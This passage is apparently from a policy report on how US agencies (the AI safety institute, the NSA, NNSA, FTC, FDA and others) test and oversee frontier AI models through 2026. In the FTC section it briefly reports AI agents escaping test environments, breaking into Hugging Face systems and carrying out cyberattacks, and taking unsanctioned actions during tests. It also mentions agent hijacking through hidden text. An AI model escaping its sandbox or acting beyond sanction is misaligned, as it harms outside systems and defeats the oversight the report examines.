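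The memorandum also required any agency that tested AI systems for safety to share its results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, it would tell the developer mainly through the institute. The institute had to send the president a summary of findings at least once a year. Agencies could still test products they were thinking of buying, and the institute had no part in judging AI for military or intelligence use.

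Under this arrangement, the institute and the NSA would have overlapped on hacking by the GAO's definitions, since both would measure the same kind of ability. Biden intended that overlap and called the classified tests "complementary". Those tests could draw on knowledge of secret attack methods, which the institute's unclassified tests had to leave out. The two kinds of testing hardly overlapped in the nuclear field.

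### What Trump revoked and what remains

Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This removed the reporting duty's basis in the order. The 2024 memorandum stayed in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

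The new memorandum is mainly about speeding up military and intelligence use of AI. Its public text does not direct the NNSA to test models for nuclear risks and contains no 30-day rule for sharing results. It does not mention the institute, and Trump did not address it to the commerce secretary. Agencies must "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with industry, but only "when practicable". The nuclear testing task may have been kept in a classified annex, which was due within 90 days.

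The memorandum gives the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The NSA's centre, along with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence director, must also partner with willing companies to secure their technology, which may include joint red-teaming. Executive Order 14409, signed three days earlier, had already given the NSA a larger role in testing models' hacking abilities.

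The institute remained industry's main contact because Secretary Lutnick's 2025 statement had renewed that role independently of Biden's memorandum. Its agreements with developers also remained in effect, and TRAINS continued.

### TRAINS

The taskforce began on 20 November 2024, less than a month after Biden's memorandum. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, the Pentagon's digital and AI office and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. By May 2026, experts from more than ten agencies were taking part. The members were to develop new tests and assess risks together, and to run red-teaming exercises. The work covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

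In theory, this division of labour lets a developer deal with one office instead of ten, and lets the institute ask a weapons laboratory whether a model's answer is dangerous. The taskforce also offered the laboratories a way to get early access to models. Jessica Baweja, a psychologist at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, said it gave AI safety experts a chance to evaluate models "before they are deployed" (PNNL, 2024).

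Very little of the taskforce's work is public, and it has no known reports of its own. NIST says that evaluators from other agencies regularly give feedback through TRAINS, but not how many take part or what changed as a result. The best public example of this kind of cooperation is the advice that NSA and CISA specialists gave on the o1 test, which was useful but much more limited than a joint national security assessment.

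### Did the agencies need the institute?

One reading of this history is that the older agencies already had the expertise. The NNSA knew which nuclear information was dangerous, and the NSA and CISA knew how attackers break into networks. Biden relied on that knowledge when he divided the classified work among them. On this view, the government needed an office to pass models to the right specialists, but not an institute with its own testers.

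The nuclear case supports this reading well, but the evidence on hacking is weaker because a tester also needs practice in evaluating models. In the o1 test, the institutes ran the hacking tasks and the cyber agencies only gave advice. The NSA may have been able to run such tests in secret, but nothing in CISA's public plans suggests that it could. For chemical and biological risks, the 2024 memorandum's plans for future tests suggest that no older agency had a complete classified programme ready.

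On another reading, the agencies needed a civilian body to obtain access to models and combine the results. Baweja's comment fits this view, and so does the situation in spring 2026, when the institute was reportedly testing Mythos while CISA had no access to it. But the NNSA and the NSA obtained models without known help from the institute. An agency with rare secrets or a powerful position can probably arrange its own access, while a smaller civilian office has less to offer a developer.

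CISA's trouble getting Mythos also counts against the institute as a gateway, because the institute's access did not extend to every agency that works with it. CISA had been a founding member of TRAINS but did not get the model through its membership. It may have wanted Mythos for defending networks, which an agreement about testing would not necessarily cover.

The case for a civilian body is stronger for combining results on different risks. A developer needs to know about a model's hacking, biological and nuclear risks together, since all three may require changes to the same safeguards, but most of its engineers have no security clearance. Anthropic wrote that the hardest part of the nuclear project was the gap between a security agency and a private company. An institute whose work is mostly unclassified can avoid some of that difficulty, although it cannot share a secret finding until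 the agency that owns it agrees.

This supports having a coordinator, but only indirectly supports having an AI safety institute, because another civilian office could have collected the results. The argument also depends on agencies sending their results. Nobody outside government knows how often they followed the 30-day rule, and no public instruction has required them to since June 2026.

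## What consumer-protection and sectoral regulators cover

The AI safety institutes and the security agencies relied on developers' consent to test their models, but regulators can compel companies to comply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can force a company to produce documents, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the market, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a carmaker to recall its cars. Critics who want to rely on existing bodies therefore have a stronger case here. If the law already covers what AI does to people, an institute that can only ask for cooperation looks like a weaker version of a regulator.

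### "No AI exemption"

On 25 April 2023, four federal enforcers issued a joint statement about AI. They were the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's civil rights division, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law. "Existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems," they wrote (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Federal agencies issue joint statement on potential for unlawful bias and discrimination*, 2023). Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, was blunter in the CFPB's announcement: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

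Under credit law, for example, a lender owes a rejected applicant the same explanation whether a clerk or a model made the decision. The CFPB told lenders in 2022 that having a complex algorithm did not excuse them from explaining a rejection. It also invited engineers to report discrimination they knew about inside their companies, which could alert it to a problem before any customer complained.

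The four agencies' announcement covers discrimination in lending, housing and employment, as well as fraud and unfair competition. It does not mention weapons or hacking. No AI safety institute existed yet, so the agencies were not comparing themselves with one.

In December 2024, the report of the House of Representatives' bipartisan task force on AI similarly recommended that sectoral regulators use their existing authority over AI in their own fields, and that lawmakers check whether a problem is really new before they write a law for it. Thierer had given the House the same advice nine months earlier. Bank examiners already know how lending goes wrong, and medical device reviewers know the harm a missed diagnosis can do, so they don't need a new agency to explain those risks to them.

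Jay Obernolte, one of the task force's two chairs, had also sponsored the House bill to put the US institute into law. He evidently thought a government could leave AI products to their sectoral regulators and still need an institute. His position is consistent, because sectoral regulation determines who oversees AI in banks and hospitals, but not who tests a model that has no particular use yet.

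### What sets each agency's powers in motion

The FTC has the widest reach of these agencies. It enforces more than 80 laws, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, and it told the Senate that its work covers most sectors of the economy (FTC, 2026). Its main tool against AI companies is a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

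Workado, for example, advertised its tool as 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate, which is little better than guessing if half the texts come from each. The FTC ordered Workado to stop making misleading claims and to notify its customers. The case depended on a product on sale, an advertisement for it, and a test result that contradicted the advertisement.

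The words "likely to cause" mean that the FTC doesn't have to wait for an injury. It can also ask a court to stop a company that is about to break the law. In principle, then, the FTC may already have the power to block the release of a dangerous model. But it would need evidence that the release was likely to injure consumers, and the best evidence would come from testing the model.

When investigating a possible violation, the FTC can demand documents, written answers, testimony and physical objects, but it is unclear whether this extends to a working copy of an unreleased model. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study without suspecting a violation. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

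The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and it judges intent largely from the maker's labels and advertising. Makers of most riskier devices need the FDA's permission before they can sell them. A chatbot that people ask about rashes is not normally a device if its developer does not market it for that purpose. A start-up that builds a skin-cancer detector on the chatbot's underlying model has to satisfy the FDA, although it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

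Bank supervisors look at how a bank manages its models. Their approach dates from 2011 guidance by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks. The two agencies expected a bank to understand a model's limits, have people who did not build it check it, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes, even if the bank had bought the model from someone else. Supervisors can also examine some services that outside firms perform for banks, but this does not extend to an unreleased model, because it is not yet providing a service to any bank.

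NHTSA mostly acts after a vehicle is sold. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates when it sees signs of a defect. In December 2023, after such an investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change its Autopilot driver-assistance software. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Neither the US nor the UK institute could impose such a duty on a developer.

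| Agency | Whom it regulates | When its powers usually begin | Can it demand an unreleased general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Most businesses | When it suspects unfair or deceptive conduct | Documents and testimony about the model, yes; a working copy, unclear |
| FDA | Makers of medical products | Before sale, and during some clinical trials | No, unless the maker intends a medical use |
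| Bank supervisors | Banks and some of their suppliers | When a bank uses a model or plans to | No |
| NHTSA | Makers of vehicles and their equipment | After sale, on signs of a defect | No, unless it is part of a vehicle |

### An AI tool that diagnoses eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Staff in a family doctor's office take the photographs, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year, without a specialist having to look at the images first.

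The FDA's announcement described a study of 900 diabetic patients at ten clinics. The program detected 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. If a clinic screened 1,000 patients, 200 of whom had more than mild disease, the program would find about 175 of them, miss about 25, and send about 84 other patients to a specialist unnecessarily.

Whether those numbers are good enough is a medical judgment that depends on how much sight a patient could lose in the year before the next screening and how long the wait for a specialist is. The FDA employs physicians and statisticians to make such judgments. If an AI safety institute reviewed the same program's clinical accuracy for the same manufacturer, it would be duplicating the FDA's work even on the strict definition, because it would be providing the same service to the same recipient.

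One known weakness of the FDA's reviews is that a manufacturer can often get permission to sell a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, sometimes without a new clinical trial. That may be a reason to strengthen the FDA's rules, but a second reviewer with less medical knowledge would not help much.

An institute might still contribute if the diagnostic tool ran on a general-purpose model. The US institute has studied how attackers hijack AI agents, and it could use the same methods to test whether hidden text in a patient's record could change a diagnosis. This would overlap with the FDA's work, since the FDA already requires makers of connected devices to address cybersecurity, but the two bodies could reasonably share the task.

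### A general-purpose model that could help make a pathogen

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model that can guide a person with modest training through growing a dangerous virus. The developer never intended it for medicine and has not yet sold it to anyone, so it is not a medical device, a bank's model or part of a car. No consumer has seen an advertisement for it, so the FTC has no advertising claim to check.

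The health and agriculture departments regulate pathogens by requiring laboratories that hold certain dangerous organisms to register and accept inspections. Developing a biological weapon is also a crime. But these laws apply to people who hold organisms or set out to make a weapon, so they don't cover a developer just because its model can explain how to grow a virus.

Following both products from training to harm shows where the agencies' powers begin.

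| Stage | Eye-disease tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The FDA gives advice if the maker asks for it | No regulator in the first table has a routine role |
| Testing before release | The FDA oversees trials that could seriously endanger patients | An institute can test the model if the developer agrees |
| Decision to release | The FDA must authorise the sale | The developer decides |
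| Ordinary use | The FDA receives reports of malfunctions; the FTC can act on false advertising | The FTC can act if the developer misled customers about its safeguards |
| Harm | The FDA can order a recall | Police and health agencies respond; the FTC can investigate the developer |

For the eye-disease tool, a regulator has a role at every stage, and a recall can prevent further harm. An institute is the only body in the table that could examine the general-purpose model before release, and it would need the developer's permission. A recall would do little good after somebody had released a virus or the developer had published the model's weights.

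The FTC might treat the release of such a model as unfair because it is likely to cause substantial injury, but the agency's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has taken a narrow view of a similar question. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented, arguing that a tool with lawful uses does not become illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, after he had become chairman. A model that can help both biologists and terrorists also has lawful uses. Ferguson might still distinguish the two cases, because such a model is far more dangerous than a generator of fake reviews, and a later chairman might disagree with him altogether. A developer therefore could not know in advance whether the FTC would treat a release as unfair.

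The pathogen case shows that consumer-protection and sectoral regulators would not have done the biological testing as part of their existing jobs. It does not show that the government needs an institute to do it, because the Energy Department's laboratories could perhaps do this testing, as its nuclear specialists did for nuclear weapons.

### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

In summer 2026 the FTC opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had reported that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

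The agency sent the two companies civil subpoenas on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

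This is the best evidence for the critics' view of regulators. Neither institute can make OpenAI answer a question. When OpenAI and Anthropic described the flaws that government testers had helped them fix, they chose what to disclose. The FTC can demand the rest. Curi reports that some of the incidents involved unreleased models, so the FTC's demands also cover activity before release. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, a warning that a voluntary recommendation would be unlikely to prompt.

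So far, there is no public sign that the investigation has included technical testing. Journalists have described demands for documents and testimony, and none of their reports mentions FTC staff running a model. The documents may well include the companies' own test results, but a reader with no experience of such tests would struggle to judge them, or to notice that a faulty tool had lowered a score, as happened at first in the UK institute's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

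Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites a CBS News report that the FTC also planned to request information from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. If it does, the investigation will depend partly on testing that others have already done.

It is harder to say whether the FTC provided advance warning. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their isolated environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation was already under way by then, so the agency was not simply reacting to the disclosure. But nothing public indicates that it knew of the breach before OpenAI disclosed it, and the subpoenas went out about twelve weeks after the disclosure.

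Testing does not guarantee safety either. The Hugging Face breach happened during OpenAI's own tests, and models also took unsanctioned actions during the UK institute's tests. But testing can stop a release, unlike a request for old documents. Walker reports that on 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model performed poorly on safety tests. Those may have been the company's own tests, so the episode supports testing before release but offers little evidence about who should do it.

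The FTC would also have trouble obtaining money from a company that had been careless with an unreleased model. A 2021 Supreme Court decision removed the tool the agency had used for decades to win refunds for consumers. Gould (2026), the FTC's acting inspector general, explains in *FY 2025 Report on the FTC’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* that if a company has broken no specific rule, the agency must now win an administrative case before going to a federal court. Gould adds that the FTC has to calculate how much consumers lost, which would be difficult if a model had attacked another company's servers. The FTC can still win orders that change how a company behaves, and these may matter more here.

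Relying on enforcers still leaves overlap. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot. Florida's attorney general had already asked a court for a temporary injunction against the company, alleging inadequate safety measures. The states and the FTC may ask OpenAI for many of the same documents.

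### Staff and expertise

The FTC is much larger than the US institute, but it has been shrinking. It had the equivalent of 1,292 full-time staff in fiscal year 2024 and 1,225 in 2025, according to the FTC. About 250 people left during fiscal 2025, nearly double the usual number, after the agency offered incentives to leave. Gould reports that it hired only three attorneys between the change of administration in January 2025 and the end of September. By February 2026 it was bringing in 15 more attorneys, 10 paralegals and seven statisticians, though Congress had cut its 2026 funding by about 10%, to $383.6 million.

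The FTC's consumer-protection staff mostly have the skills an agency needs for lawsuits. Its budget request for 2027 divides 583 consumer-protection posts by activity, including 71 for privacy and identity protection, 69 for advertising, and 38 for litigation technology and analysis. None of the categories is for testing AI models. The FTC may still have people who could do this in its Office of Technology, which the request treats as a support office and whose staff it does not list separately.

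Any testers at the FTC would probably work in its Office of Technology. When the FTC created the office in early 2023, it planned to hire about 12 people, including AI experts and security engineers. Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* reported that this would roughly double the agency's number of technologists, which implies a total of about two dozen. In late February 2025, the FTC dismissed around a dozen employees across several offices, including the Office of Technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025).

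The FTC can also pay outside experts, including people who test AI models, to work on a particular case. Gould has found that the cost of expert witnesses is hard to predict, although the agency has controlled it better in recent years. Hiring an expert is a reasonable way to establish what a model did for a lawsuit, but it wouldn't work well for examining every major new model because the FTC would need a case first.

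The FDA has much more experience with AI than the FTC does. By the end of 2024 it had authorised about 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Its reviewers know how to judge whether a program reads a scan accurately for a certain group of patients. They have had much less reason to learn how to get past a chatbot's safeguards or measure its skill at hacking. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it promised to spare drug and device reviewers.

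### Giving the regulators their own testers

Critics can reasonably reply to these staffing numbers that the government could hire testers for the regulators instead of creating an institute. The numbers involved are small. The FTC planned to add about 12 technologists, which would have matched the whole staff of the US institute in 2024/25. The institute's $10 million a year is also about what the FTC expected to spend on setting up a single system for complaints about intimate images that websites fail to remove.

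Testers inside a regulator would have one clear advantage, because their employer could act on what they found. If the US institute discovers that a company's safeguards are much weaker than advertised, it can tell the company but cannot force it to fix them. An FTC tester could pass the same result to the agency's lawyers.

But developers would then have a reason to cooperate less. They gave the institutes early access to models, sometimes with reduced safeguards, partly because neither institute could punish them. A company that expected its test results to become evidence in a lawsuit would probably let its lawyers decide what to share. The FTC could issue subpoenas, but these are slow, and early testing has to finish in the short time before a model's release.

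There is also a political risk. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny, and it was the only company the FTC named when it confirmed the demands for testimony. Ferguson has also accused AI firms of trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. Companies under investigation often complain of unfair treatment, so Anthropic's warning is weak evidence of bias. Still, an enforcer has to choose its targets, and a rival's lawyers could use any sign of selective treatment to attack the test results as well.

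It is also unclear which regulator should get the testers. The FDA, the bank supervisors, NHTSA and the FTC may all deal with products built on the same few frontier models. If each hired a team to examine those models, four groups would run much the same tests, which is the duplication that critics want to avoid. Putting one team at the FTC would be cheaper, but its staff would spend much of their time on hacking and biological weapons, which have little to do with consumer protection, and Congress would probably have to give the FTC a new mandate for that work. Many people who prefer existing agencies also oppose new powers over AI, and a testing team with subpoena power would be a more forceful regulator than the institute they object to.

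A team shared by several regulators would avoid most of these problems, and it would look a lot like the US institute. If the FTC and NHTSA joined the institute's taskforce, TRAINS, they could get technical help with investigations without building their own laboratories.

They would still have to agree with the institute on which results an enforcer could see. The 2024 Senate bill would have kept other agencies from seeing most of the confidential material that companies volunteered. Such a rule protects the institute's access to models, but it could leave the FTC investigating a flaw that government testers had found months earlier.

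## The move of US model testing towards the NSA in 2026

Until June 2026, the claim that an older agency could do the US institute's testing was mostly a guess. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which AI models are so good at hacking that the government should examine them before release. This change is the closest thing to a real trial of the claim, though an imperfect one, because the institute went on testing and most of the NSA's work is secret.

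A month earlier, the administration had been considering having the Pentagon safety test the models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The order instead covers the most capable models of any developer that agrees to take part, whether or not governments use them.

### Section 3 of the order

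Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) assigned two tasks, due within 60 days, to the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA director) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the CISA director).

The first task was to build a classified set of tests to measure a model's advanced hacking abilities. The departments also had to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.

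The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. It has three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

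The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The first two steps are also slightly circular, since the government gets access to a model because the model is covered, but can hardly decide whether it is covered without testing it or relying on the developer's results. The framework may settle this, but the White House has not published it.

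NIST has only an advisory role. The three departments had to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, when they designed the tests and the framework, but the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST about a particular model. The order does not mention the institute. The law firm Ropes & Gray called putting an intelligence agency in the lead on evaluating commercial AI a significant choice. It also wrongly described the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, overlooking three new testing agreements that the institute had signed four weeks earlier.

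Under its final clause, nothing in Section 3 authorises the government to require a licence, permit or advance clearance for a new model, so a developer can decline to take part and release its model anyway. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that major developers might refuse, the threshold might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the danger. It also noted that the order relies on existing funds and does not make clear who has the resources to build the benchmark.

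### How voluntary the reviews were

The government used other powers within weeks. In June it forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model on security grounds. Sy and Hudgins called this step unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had put export controls on two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. The administration then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned.

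Other developers cooperated without such an order. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Both companies would have known what had just happened to Anthropic. The bar on licensing applies only to section 3 and does not limit export controls, so a developer that refuses a voluntary review runs a real risk of facing them.

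It isn't clear whether the NSA, the institute or both tested these models. The NSA was evidently not in full control, because parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export dispute, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

### The halt to the institute's publications

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The institute was to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda,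 without confirming or denying the instruction.

The Journal also reported that some officials believed the order was giving a new group work that the institute already did, which would make the NSA's programme the duplicate, not the institute. These officials are anonymous, and some may have been defending their own office, but the institute's record of testing models' hacking abilities supports their view.

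Later events suggest that the halt was only partial. In early November the Associated Press still described publication as stopped, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 had come out in July, and the draft guidance on uplift followed later in November. Both exceptions would be consistent with a narrower rule against reporting on American companies' models, though no official has described one. Such a rule would also have changed less than the headlines implied, because most of the evaluations the institute had published since early 2025 were of Chinese models.

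Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He asked the White House to let the institute work alongside the NSA and publish its findings as far as possible. He praised the NSA's expertise in cybersecurity and did not ask the White House to take back the agency's new role. In his view, published findings help outside researchers and companies that test AI, and help American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

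Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share test results with developers. The wording is ambiguous, because the order mentions sharing assessments "as appropriate" and then leaves "such a determination" to the director, which may refer only to deciding whether a model is covered. If Budd is right, an intelligence chief decides whether a company learns what government testers found in its model. The institute's agreements, by contrast, provide for both sides to share results, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic came to fix the flaws they described in 2025.

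### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not say what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order makes the tests and the threshold secret but not the framework, so people in Washington had expected to read it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

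The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said that only participating companies would ever see it. The choice of trusted partners was also unclear to outsiders, including whether a foreign government could be one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". By early September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework, and the group Protect Democracy had criticised it, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

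There are good reasons to keep hacking tests secret, but they do not apply to the rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and who qualifies as a trusted partner. A bank that wants early access to a covered model to repair its own systems cannot find out how to request it.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one leaked provision, citing three people familiar with the policy: it would not apply to open-weight models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download. Defense One later reported the same exemption. The exemption makes some sense, because the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and the NSA can download them without anyone's permission once they are released. But a developer cannot withdraw published weights, so a warning could prevent an open-weight model's spread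 only if it came before release. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 in the weeks before its release, and the NSA's programme would have exempted it.

### The September accord

In September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing" from the leading developers, according to the Associated Press investigation that ABC News carried. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the developers.

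In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. This part of the policy makes the companies and the auditors they choose responsible for the checking, rather than the NSA or the institute. An auditor can cover subjects the NSA's programme leaves out, but it depends on the developer for its fee.

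Meanwhile the institute was moving closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its officials had been asked to report informally to an office there. Critics worried that the administration might soften the findings to suit the industry, while others hoped that being nearer the president would bring the institute more attention and money. Both could happen. Either way, an institute that reports to the president's staff and publishes little is a weaker example of an independent civilian tester than the one the NSA's programme joined in June.

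### What is known about the NSA's capacity

The best evidence on the record is a remark by Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, at an industry event in August. It shows that the agency wanted access to AI models, but not what access it already had. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba said, and he described extensive conversations with the companies that build them. He did not name a company or confirm that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on a government network, or testing it for dangers.

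The NSA was using advanced models by then. Current and former officials told the New York Times that it was testing versions of Mythos on the defences of American military networks, and measuring how well the model found weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Such testing resembles a capability evaluation more than ordinary office use does. The institute looks for dangerous abilities so that developers can guard against them, while the NSA, which spies on foreign networks, may also want to use some of those abilities itself.

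The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, according to current and former officials quoted in a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted in May. That is 900 times the institute's annual budget, but the comparison overstates the NSA's advantage because the chips are for several agencies, which will use them for espionage as well as testing. The article also reports that officials feared a shortage of chips was making the agencies fall behind in testing and using new models. This is a reason to doubt that the agencies were ready less than two weeks before the order.

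The boldest claims come from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". According to the article, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and only the NSA has the skill and staff both to red-team the top models and to handle an unexpected crisis in encryption.

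The article cites no source for any of this. The part about the government pulling back a model is believable, because Anthropic's two models in June are public examples. The claim that the NSA has a unique ability is wrong if it means that no other agency can red-team a top model. The institute had done so dozens of times, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had tested Claude for nuclear risks. But the claim is probably right if it means that only the NSA can both red-team a top model and judge a new attack on encryption, because few other employers have as many code-breakers.

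### The encryption findings

The NSA's advantage is clearest in encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government during 2026 that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind some of these systems. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three paused.

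On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA had already issued a public warning and guidance on moving to those standards, sooner than the companies had expected.

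Handling this well required specialists who could judge whether the mathematics was sound, how much computing an attack would take and which government systems were exposed. The NSA has worked on these questions for decades. The institute lacks that experience, and its small staff focuses on what models can do. Critics of the institute are right that an older agency was better prepared for this one danger.

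But the developers briefed the institute as well as the NSA. VandeHei does not explain why or describe what the institute did with the information. The developers probably briefed it because it was still their main official contact for testing, the role the commerce secretary had given it in 2025. So six months after the order, the companies had not treated the NSA as a replacement for the institute, even in the agency's strongest field.

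The NSA may now want more than early access. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research. The ideas include security clearances for the most sensitive work and limits on how far commercial users can search for weaknesses in encryption, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. No such rule exists yet. It would need a legal basis other than section 3, and it would make the NSA a regulator. People who wanted existing agencies to do the work because they feared a new AI regulator might find that outcome worse.

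### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a more basic objection to the order, which is that the NSA's director helps to set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. It adds that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to notice a mistake.

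Such a mistake could make the screening too lax or too strict. If the benchmark consisted mainly of attacks on office networks, a model unusually good at attacking water treatment equipment might score below the threshold. Its developer would then not be asked for early access under the framework, and the plants' operators would get no warning. If the tests were too easy, models that add little to what hackers can already do would score above the threshold and be delayed. In both cases the developer might not know why its model got the score it did, since it may never see the tests.

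Many public bodies, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), both write standards and apply them, and the institute also chooses its own tests. But a drug company can read the FDA's rules in advance and challenge a decision in court. The institute published enough about its methods for outsiders to find small inconsistencies in its scores, and its verdicts had no formal consequences. The NSA's decisions trigger a request for access, so the usual protections matter more, but the decisions are secret and those protections are missing. The order lists officials to consult, which is some protection, but they can only advise. CISA, the other agency on the list with technical staff, had been through deep job cuts. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cited such cuts as one reason to doubt that the administration could oversee AI risks.

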